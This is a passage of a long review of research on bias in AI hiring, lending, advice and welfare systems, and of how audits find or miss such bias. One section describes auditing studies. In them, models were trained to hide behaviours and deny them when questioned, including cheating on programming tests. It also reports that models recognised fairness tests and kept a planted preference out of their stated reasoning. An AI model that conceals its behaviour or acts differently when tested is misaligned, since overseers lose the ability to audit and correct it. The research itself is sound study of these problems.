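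Model generation cannot fully explain the differences between audits, because GPT-3.5 Turbo alone produced opposite results. It favoured men by 1.92 points in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test but gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' audit. OpenAI updated the model without changing its name, which may explain some of the difference, but the rest must come from how the researchers tested it.

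The results probably depend partly on whether the model compares candidates or judges them one at a time. Rozado found that models preferred women when choosing between candidates, but rated men and women almost equally when scoring each CV separately. A slight preference could explain this. A model that adds a tenth of a point to every woman's score will barely change the average rating, but it will choose the woman whenever two candidates are otherwise equal. Forced choices therefore make a small bias much easier to detect, but they also make it look larger than it would be among applicants with very different qualifications.

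Comparisons can also mislead, because a model may favour whichever candidate is listed first. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate in 57.2% of cases, a stronger preference than the one for women. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger. A tester who always listed the woman first would mistake this advantage for a bias in favour of women.

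The wording of the prompt may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite an audit in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of statements in 12 languages, with men and women swapped in the second statement of each pair. Every model favoured female managers overall. But they rejected the claims they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite claims, so a test with only one version of each statement would misjudge the strength of the preference.

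Job advertisements could also affect which sex a model favours. *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men* describes a test of six mid-sized open models on 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. Women received fewer callbacks than equally qualified men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models date from 2024, but the models from that year that Gao and colleagues tested already favoured women or neither sex. Different job descriptions are a plausible reason for the different results, but the two tests also differ in models, country and task.

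The choice of names can affect the result of a bias test. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. They found that matching the names by frequency in a different way could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. A model may simply handle familiar names differently from rare ones. An employer who wants to know whether a screening tool is biased needs to test the same model, prompt and type of output that its recruiters will use.

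### Associations and dialect

Developers train language models to avoid open discrimination, so some researchers look for bias indirectly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a psychological test of how readily people link groups with ideas. They gave a model two names and a list of words and asked it to write one of the names beside each word. A model that puts a woman's name beside "home" and a man's beside "salary" shows a stereotyped association. In a second test, they asked the model to divide roles or tasks between two people. Eight models that appeared unbiased when asked directly still showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

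A model's associations do not necessarily affect its decisions about real cases. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. Asked to guess the social status of people with different surnames, seven of eight models rated elite surnames significantly higher than common ones. The gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 62 points out of 100. The models then assessed applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same qualifications under each surname. For five of the eight, including Gemini, any effect of an elite surname was too small to matter by a standard set in advance, and none of the other three consistently favored the elite. Models with stronger associations did not reliably make more biased decisions, although eight models are too few to estimate that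 relationship well.

Both sets of results could be correct. The models in the Chilean test were given detailed qualifications, while Bai and colleagues gave theirs little reason other than the stereotype to prefer either person. If that explains the difference, association tests are a better guide to what a model will do when it has little information about a person than when it has a lot.

Dialect is another indirect signal. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how models responded to texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. These models are now several generations old.

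*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) included dialect in a test of a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and two small open models. In 14.8 million prompts, users asked for medical, legal or salary advice, and the researchers signalled race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals pointed to racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using a single signal would have disagreed with the majority direction about a third of the time. Names usually gave results close to parity, while the results for dialect went against the majority direction in six of the nine combinations. The dialect problem has not gone away, but it is less uniform than the earlier results suggested. The tasks differed from those in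 Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, so this is not a direct repeat of it.

The models may not have been reacting to race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label but only 9.7% of those in African American English. OLMo-2, one of the open models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. It may have been responding to simpler or less formal language. That would still be a bias associated with dialect, and it would affect people who speak that way whatever the model inferred about them.

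### Political lean

Tests of political bias can use the same approach with the names of politicians. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences that contained the answer to a question. Given a sentence in which X had undisclosed business ties, for example, a model should detect a conflict of interest whoever X is. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, and in separate tests the names of countries and companies, and measured how far each name moved the model's answer from the average for that sentence. The tests covered 16 models, three languages and four kinds of prompt, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

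The models treated politicians of the left and centre slightly more favourably than those of the right. Average scores were +0.040 for the left and centre and −0.052 for the right, in units of the typical variation between names. Scores for individual politicians differed more, from +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern to −0.87 for Donald Trump. The bias ran in the same direction in English, Russian and Chinese, but it depended partly on the task, and far-right politicians did slightly better than others on questions about leadership. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it, and larger models were more biased.

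The audit cannot separate a politician's ideology from everything else a model has learned about that politician, even with 1.9 billion data points. Silvio Berlusconi's score of −0.63, for example, might reflect his politics, his criminal trials or both. Using many politicians helps only if such differences average out between left and right. The audit also covered only models with downloadable weights, so it did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

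The companies behind the first two have published tests of their own, using questions instead of names. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for each party's position on the same issue. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5.

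The outputs in a CV test should be identical, but good arguments for two opposing policies should differ. Comparing them means judging whether the model argued for each policy equally thoroughly and willingly. Both companies mainly used their own models to judge this, and those models may share the bias they were supposed to detect. Newer models have since replaced all the ones the companies tested.

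### What these tests can miss

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the applications for Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, warns that names associated with a race also suggest social class, and that some signal race more clearly than others. A difference in results between two names therefore shows that the model treats the names differently, but not why. Changing only the name can also miss a bias. A model that marks down career breaks could give the same CV identical scores under a man's and a woman's name, and still reject more women because more of them have taken breaks.

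Comparing two groups with each other can also hide an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without names on eight AI platforms. In a later version of the paper, a fast Gemini model gave one weak CV a lower score whenever it had a name, male or female. Webster also found that some apparently unbiased systems were merely matching keywords. A system may pass a bias test only because it cannot tell a good applicant from a bad one.

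A model's responses to artificial prompts may not predict its behaviour in use. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked all the candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. It is therefore unclear whether recognising the test changed their behaviour. Adding realistic detail to a prompt can also change the measured bias. Some test tasks do not match the real job. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases for *AgentFairBench* objected that a yes-or-no decision makes little sense in triage, which sets priorities and does not reject patients.

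Testers can also miss a bias because they only test the attributes they think of, and the obvious ones may not matter most. In Young and Matthews's audit, race and sex made no detectable difference to pain treatment, but the share of responses giving the same white male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that tested only for racial and sex bias could approve any of those systems without noticing how differently they would treat its patients.

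## Searching for biases nobody has thought of

A CV-screening model's ratings could depend on an applicant's hobbies, spelling or email address, and an auditor may not think to run a paired test for any of these.

Reviewers cannot find such biases in hiring decisions just by reading the model's stated reasoning to see which facts it relies on, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The paper examines 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the signs of the candidate's race or sex changed. The stated reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may reveal more in difficult tasks, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. A model can accept or reject a CV without such steps and still produce a plausible explanation.

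### An automated search

Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that proposes possible biases and tests them. It needs a set of similar cases and the model's answers, but no access to the model's internals. They used it on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. For each case, the model being tested had to reason step by step and then accept or reject the applicant.

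The program first sorts the cases into ten groups with similar content and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases and lists attributes that might sway a biased person, such as the formality of the writing. It has no access to the tested model's answers. For the hiring task, it proposed 260 attributes. The program then removed duplicates and any attribute it could not vary without changing something else, which left 90.

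Another language model writes two versions of each case, one with the attribute being tested and one without. For example, a loan applicant writes "diligently managing my finances" in the formal version and "pretty good about handling my money" in the casual one. The tested model judges both versions, and the cases where its decision changes provide the evidence, as in McNemar's test.

If the model's stated reasoning cites an attribute as a factor in more than 30% of the flipped cases, the program drops that attribute, because it is designed to find only unverbalized biases. To save money, it also drops attributes that the model already cites routinely when it judges the original cases.

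To limit false positives, the program uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested. With 80 attributes, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,600 tests.

Testing every attribute on every case would be expensive, so the program starts with about 200 cases and doubles the number at each stage. It can accept an attribute early, but only on very strong evidence, because each look at the data is another opportunity for a fluke. If the final threshold is one in 1,000, the threshold halfway through is about three in a million. The program drops an attribute when its chance of reaching the final threshold falls below 1%. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

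### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The program reported 52 biases, which averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6. Many of these are the same bias measured in different ways, for example by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities.

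The other biases would have been harder to guess. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved loans more often when the application was in flawless English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. The Gemma models also approved loans more often when the tone was formal, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to accept a candidate who spoke fluent Spanish, although the job did not require Spanish.

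Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four of the other models to find out whether this was a preference for languages in general. Fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German made little difference, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. The models may therefore have been responding to an ethnic association more than to a skill. But this test used only 200 CVs for each language, and none of the effects passed the program's usual threshold.

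The loan decisions described in the first section, which differed only by religion, were part of a wider pattern. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. The model also judged two versions of an application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. It rejected the version that described him as Caucasian because the income seemed too high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, but it approved the version that described him as African American and called the same income strong. A loan officer who saw only the rejection would probably agree with it, since the income is unusual for a janitor.

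### What the search can miss

The program cannot find a bias unless the proposing model suggests it or a person adds the relevant attribute to the search. An employer who wondered whether a screening model favours CVs written by AI could add that attribute, but the program was supposed to find biases that nobody had thought of.

The program can also miss small biases, because with the usual number of cases and the strict threshold it reliably detects only those of at least about 4 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on the smaller Gemma model. The search found a gender bias every time, biases towards good English and formal writing four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. The runs never contradicted each other, but an auditor who ran the search once could easily have missed the ethnic bias.

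Another weakness is that the program writes its own test cases, and some of them are strange. The religion example gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia. A model might react to the unusual combination as well as to the religion. The program uses a language model to screen out flawed pairs, but some still get through.

Dropping the attributes that a model cites can also hide large biases. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the program did not report a bias because the model's reasoning mentioned English in 79% of responses. That is correct for a search for unverbalized bias, though an employer would presumably still want to know about the effect.

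The check on the reasoning also makes mistakes. It matched human judgments on 84 of 100 examples, and most of its errors came from treating a mere mention as a reason. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentions demographic facts and then calls them irrelevant. The program reported no biases for Grok in university admissions, but it had discarded 87% of the attributes before testing them.

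### Stories and images

Many uses of AI do not involve a yes-or-no decision. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, looked for bias in stories instead. They asked three small models for short stories about people of different sexes, races and religions in 87 locations, such as a school. Each model wrote more than 29,000 two-character stories. A larger model then listed each character's traits, split compound traits into simple ones and removed any that belong to a group by definition. Software merged traits that meant the same thing.

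Each trait received a score for how distinctive it was of a group:

score = (stories about the group with the trait − lowest count for any other group) / stories about the group

A trait counted as an association if the score was above zero and its distribution across the groups was statistically significant. The method found hundreds of associations for most groups, including some an auditor might not have listed in advance, such as nervousness in women in legal settings and entrepreneurship in Black characters.

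These counts are hard to interpret, so the method is better for suggesting what to test than for measuring how biased a model is. Because the score uses the lowest count among the other groups, a trait can be "distinctive" of several groups at once. Suppose the model describes 20 of 100 white characters as nostalgic, 19 of 100 Asian characters, 18 of 100 Black characters and 5 of 100 Middle Eastern characters. The first three groups all get a positive score, although the fourth is the exception. Pan and colleagues also applied the 5% threshold to each trait separately, so some associations will be due to chance. The counts also depend on the prompt. When they asked one model for stories about conflict and disappointment, the number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524.

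An auditor who read only one story per prompt would learn even less, since a model may produce a stereotype in only a few of its possible answers. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects hundreds of answers to variants of a prompt and displays them as a branching diagram. An auditor can compare the branches for men's and women's names and see how likely each branch is. To keep the diagram readable, the tool leaves out rare sentence structures, so the diagram may still omit an unusual stereotype.

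Prompts that bring out an image model's biases are hard to find. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. A language model writes a prompt word by word, instructed not to mention sex or race. At each step, a small classifier uses the image model's internal activity to estimate how likely the picture is to show, say, a man. The search keeps the wordings that score best on both natural language and expected bias.

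Plitsis and colleagues tried this on a version of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had adjusted to reduce bias. With prompts that people had written for such tests, it depicted men 49% of the time, which looks balanced. The share rose to 59% with more detailed prompts from a language model and to 76% with prompts found by the guided search. They excluded the 22% of prompts found by the search that revealed the person's sex. Small changes in wording could have large effects. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a picture of a scientist, for example, raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

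So the adjustment had worked on the standard test prompts but not on every prompt a user might type. However, the search is designed to find the worst prompts and does not measure how often ordinary users would write one.

### Everyday choices and crowds

AI agents now book appointments, shop and send messages for people, and auditors would rarely look for bias in such small decisions. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a choice between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. GPT-5.4 then made each choice while playing 20 different characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology.

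The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 scenarios. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for example, and very conservative ones preferred paper to digital tools. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, which suggests that the model was stereotyping the group.

Some of these results must be due to chance. Alexander and colleagues tested 804 combinations of activity and attribute, and they could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, about 19% of combinations, or roughly 150, would produce a false positive even if the model had no bias. When they ran 306 of the scenarios on two other models, the groups came out in the same order in more than 92% of cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences. But the other models played the same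 characters, so any accidental difference between the groups, such as one having more shy characters, would have carried over.

Role-play may not predict how an agent would treat a real user. An agent playing a Native American character may prefer a phone call to an online form, but this does not prove that it would choose a phone call for a Native American customer.

With hundreds of possible biases, someone has to decide which to investigate. Alexander and colleagues showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults and asked which of the two more urgently needed review. People who judged the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But when the researchers pooled all 8,010 choices, about 70 cases stood out as more or less urgent than the rest, compared with 17 when they shuffled the choices at random.

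The size of the difference between groups had little effect on these choices, except in cases about politics. People gave more weight to high stakes and to groups whose members all acted alike. They also tended to overlook stereotypes they believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another found it realistic. Crowds can draw attention to biases an expert would not have considered, but they are less useful for finding biases that most people share. A recruiter who shares a model's stereotype would probably miss it too.

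### Looking inside the model

Even a well-known bias can stay hidden if the test is too simple. When Karvonen and Marks used standard hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

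The effects of these details were hard to predict. Adding a description of Meta's culture to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first and came back when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text, an obvious possible cause, made little difference. An employer who tests a prompt and then adds a sentence may need to test it again.

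Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by changing how the model represents people. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. They had a model read descriptions of white people and of Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which is roughly the scale on which the model tells the groups apart. While the model is in use, the edit moves each activation to the midpoint of that scale and leaves the rest of it alone:

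v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, u is the direction, v · u is the activation's position on the scale, and b is the midpoint. If descriptions of white people average 3 on the scale and those of Black people average 1, then b is 2. Two otherwise identical CVs with positions of 2.8 and 1.2 both move to 2, so they no longer differ on the scale. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for sex and applied both edits at every layer.

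Racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. This is an advantage over deleting names from CVs, which would leave the college in place. The result also suggests that the model's representation of race was causing the gap, not just the colleges' prestige or location.

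On a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered the scores of Mistral Small and Gemma 2 by less than half a point, but it lowered the smaller Gemma 3 model's score by 3.7 points. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a model through a company's website normally cannot use it. Someone also has to name the attribute first, and an edit for race and sex would not necessarily affect a preference for formal writing.

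### Testing the searchers

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no bias or the search missed it. Researchers can measure how well a search works by testing it on models whose biases they already know.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by instructing a Gemma model to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 tests the model was supposed to keep the preference out of its reasoning, and the program detected the preference in 34. All six failures occurred because the program wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the attribute. The 85% success rate is encouraging, but the attributes came from the program's own list, so the test does not measure how often the proposing model would omit the right attribute.

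*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder problem, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most did not disclose the behaviour when asked. Some of the behaviours are biases, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model at length and then submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any one of them was right.

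The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to generate many varied fragments of text for the target to continue, which sometimes revealed what the target had learned in training. Tools for reading a model's internals helped with some targets but were less useful overall. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target began to report faults it did not have.

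The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. An auditor does not know in advance which kind a real model resembles.

Often the agent had the evidence but did not work out what it meant. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. Human auditors may do better at this step. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. That exercise covered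 only one model, though, and people cannot repeat it once they know the answer.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tried to make a hidden preference easier to see. Their test models favoured either owls or the soft drink Fanta but behaved normally on other topics, so an auditor who does not know the topic is unlikely to ask the right question. Even when told to look for unjustified preferences, Petri, an automated auditing agent, identified the preference in 37% of sessions for owls and 33% for Fanta.

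A model with a hidden preference gives slightly different probabilities to possible next words than the original model does, on every topic. Talaei and colleagues train a small add-on that makes the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly copies the strongest and most consistent one, which in these tests was the hidden preference. The preference then appears in answers on unrelated topics, where an auditor can notice it. Petri's detection rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. Larger add-ons worked less well because they also copied the suspect model's normal behaviour on other topics.

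The improvement was smaller on a second family of models, from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. The method also requires the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities, which customers of a commercial AI system often cannot get. A liking for one animal or brand is much simpler than a demographic stereotype or political slant. Talaei and colleagues have not yet tested these more complex biases, which they expect to be harder to concentrate in a small add-on.

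These detection rates indicate how much a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If an audit with a 35.5% success rate finds nothing, the probability that the model has such a behaviour falls only from 50% to 39%. It falls to 30% with the best tool, and to 44% with the average success rate on the hardest models.

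Accidental biases could be easier to find than those researchers plant on purpose, because nobody has trained the model to deny them, or harder, because they may be spread more thinly through its behaviour. An employer has a narrower problem than the auditors in *AuditBench*, because it only needs to find biases that affect its own decisions, and it can search using the job applications it receives. A search that finds no bias is still hard to interpret unless the auditor reports which attributes it covered and how small a bias it could have detected.

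## What the records of deployed systems show

The records of a deployed system show whom it turned down. These results can differ from those of tests on invented cases, because the effect of a bias depends on who applies and what score they need. A model that takes two points out of 100 from one group does little harm if hardly anyone scores near the cutoff. A model that marks down career breaks can pass a paired test and still reject more women.

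Organisations rarely let outsiders see such records. Three exceptions are a hiring vendor, a hospital and the city of Amsterdam.

### Four million hiring decisions

The hiring vendor is pymetrics, which screens applicants with games, as described in the first section. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all these applications, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold known as the "four-fifths rule".

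Testing each position separately gave a different result. Of the 772 positions where enough applicants had stated their race to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed it. After a correction for the number of tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, 82 positions (10.6%) still did.

These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled data. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because the rule compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and that was not always white applicants.

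Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of the positions tested for them, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications. Gaps between men and women were much rarer. Grouping applicants by both race and sex makes the figures look worse, with 44% of Black women's applications going to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women. But that analysis compares a larger number of smaller groups, so the highest rate in each position is more likely to be due to chance.

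### How a total can hide the gaps

Pooling can hide a gap in one job behind an advantage in another, as in this invented example:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 0.90 |

The finance job shows adverse impact, with a z of 2.55, but the total does not. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana describes a similar example and says it roughly matches the pattern they found.

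Pooling can even hide a gap that exists in every position. Suppose the model for one position recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, while a stricter model for another position recommends 40% and 30%. The ratio is 0.75 for both. If white applicants split evenly between the two positions and 80% of Black applicants choose the first, the pooled rates are 60% and 54%, and the ratio is again 0.90.

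Even when Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions by type of occupation, nearly every group passed the four-fifths rule, although 16.7% of positions in computing and mathematics and 3.1% of those in sales had adverse impact against Black applicants. An employer that wants to know whether its own hiring has adverse impact therefore has to test each position, even if the vendor's overall figures look good.

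### Why the vendor's checks missed it

The company's own researchers had earlier studied models it built in 2019 and 2020. Across 52 models, the average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about a tenth of them would have been below 0.8. An average that looked reassuring was therefore compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found in individual positions.

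The company also tested each model before releasing it, usually on more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes a 2020 audit of this process, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues carried out and pymetrics paid for. The process passed the audit, and the auditors failed when they tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on current employees.

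The weakness, as Wilson and colleagues pointed out, was that past players may not resemble the applicants for a particular job. A model might have a ratio of 0.9 among past players. But if a bank finds most of its white applicants through university careers fairs and most of its Black applicants through a general job site, the two groups may play the games differently for reasons unrelated to race. The ratio could then fall below 0.8 without any change to the model.

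A check on real applicants should catch this. In a document for customers, pymetrics (2023) said it made "frequent checks" after a model went into use, and the company told Wilson and colleagues it replaced any model that failed. Their audit did not cover these later checks. The company may have caught and replaced some of the 82 models, but by then those models had already screened many people. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

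### Repeated rejection

The records also let researchers follow the same person from one employer to another. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them if she applies for another position. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, so an applicant could get the same score twice from what she took to be separate evaluations. Few people applied to two companies that shared a model, but different pymetrics models also tended to reject the same people. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none.

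The rate was 4% for people who applied for exactly ten positions. Much of the coverage cites this figure, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

Some applicants might be unsuitable for most jobs, so even independent employers would repeatedly reject them. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues used the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which sent invented applications to large US companies. Repeated rejection was about as common there as independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in quality and even unconnected employers would tend to agree about the weakest ones. The records therefore show that rejections clustered, but not how much of the clustering came from sharing a vendor.

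At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced usable results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people apply for only a few of the jobs on offer. In a simulation based on the kinds of positions each applicant might realistically seek, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, it would have taken 10. A recruiter who sees only her own company's applicants cannot tell that other employers are turning down the same people.

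All of these data predate the widespread use of language models in hiring, and game-based tests may behave differently from software that reads CVs. The records also end at the recommendation, so they do not include whom the employers interviewed or hired, or how well anyone did the job.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health records let researchers go further because they show what happened to patients after they were scored. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone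 else above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

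Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. A count of diagnoses could mislead, since it depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor. But measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

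The reason was that the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

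They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the aim is to find them rather than sick patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

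The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on existing data, and they went on to develop a better measure of health for a later version of the software. The fix required no special technique for removing race from the model, but someone first had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict, and the model's accuracy gave no reason to do so.

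This case also includes data on the people who reviewed the scores, which is rare. Doctors received information from each patient's medical records and insurance claims before deciding whether to enrol the patient. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The doctors' review therefore left most of the bias in place, though they may not be wholly responsible, because administrative rules also affected enrolment.

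### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government looked for bias in Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation, before putting it into use. The city hoped the model would reduce the number of investigations, find more real problems and treat vulnerable groups fairly. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports on the model's failure, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the data behind that reporting.

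The model used 15 facts about an applicant, none of which explicitly stated sex, nationality or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations, so it could have inherited the caseworkers' biases. The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants quite differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
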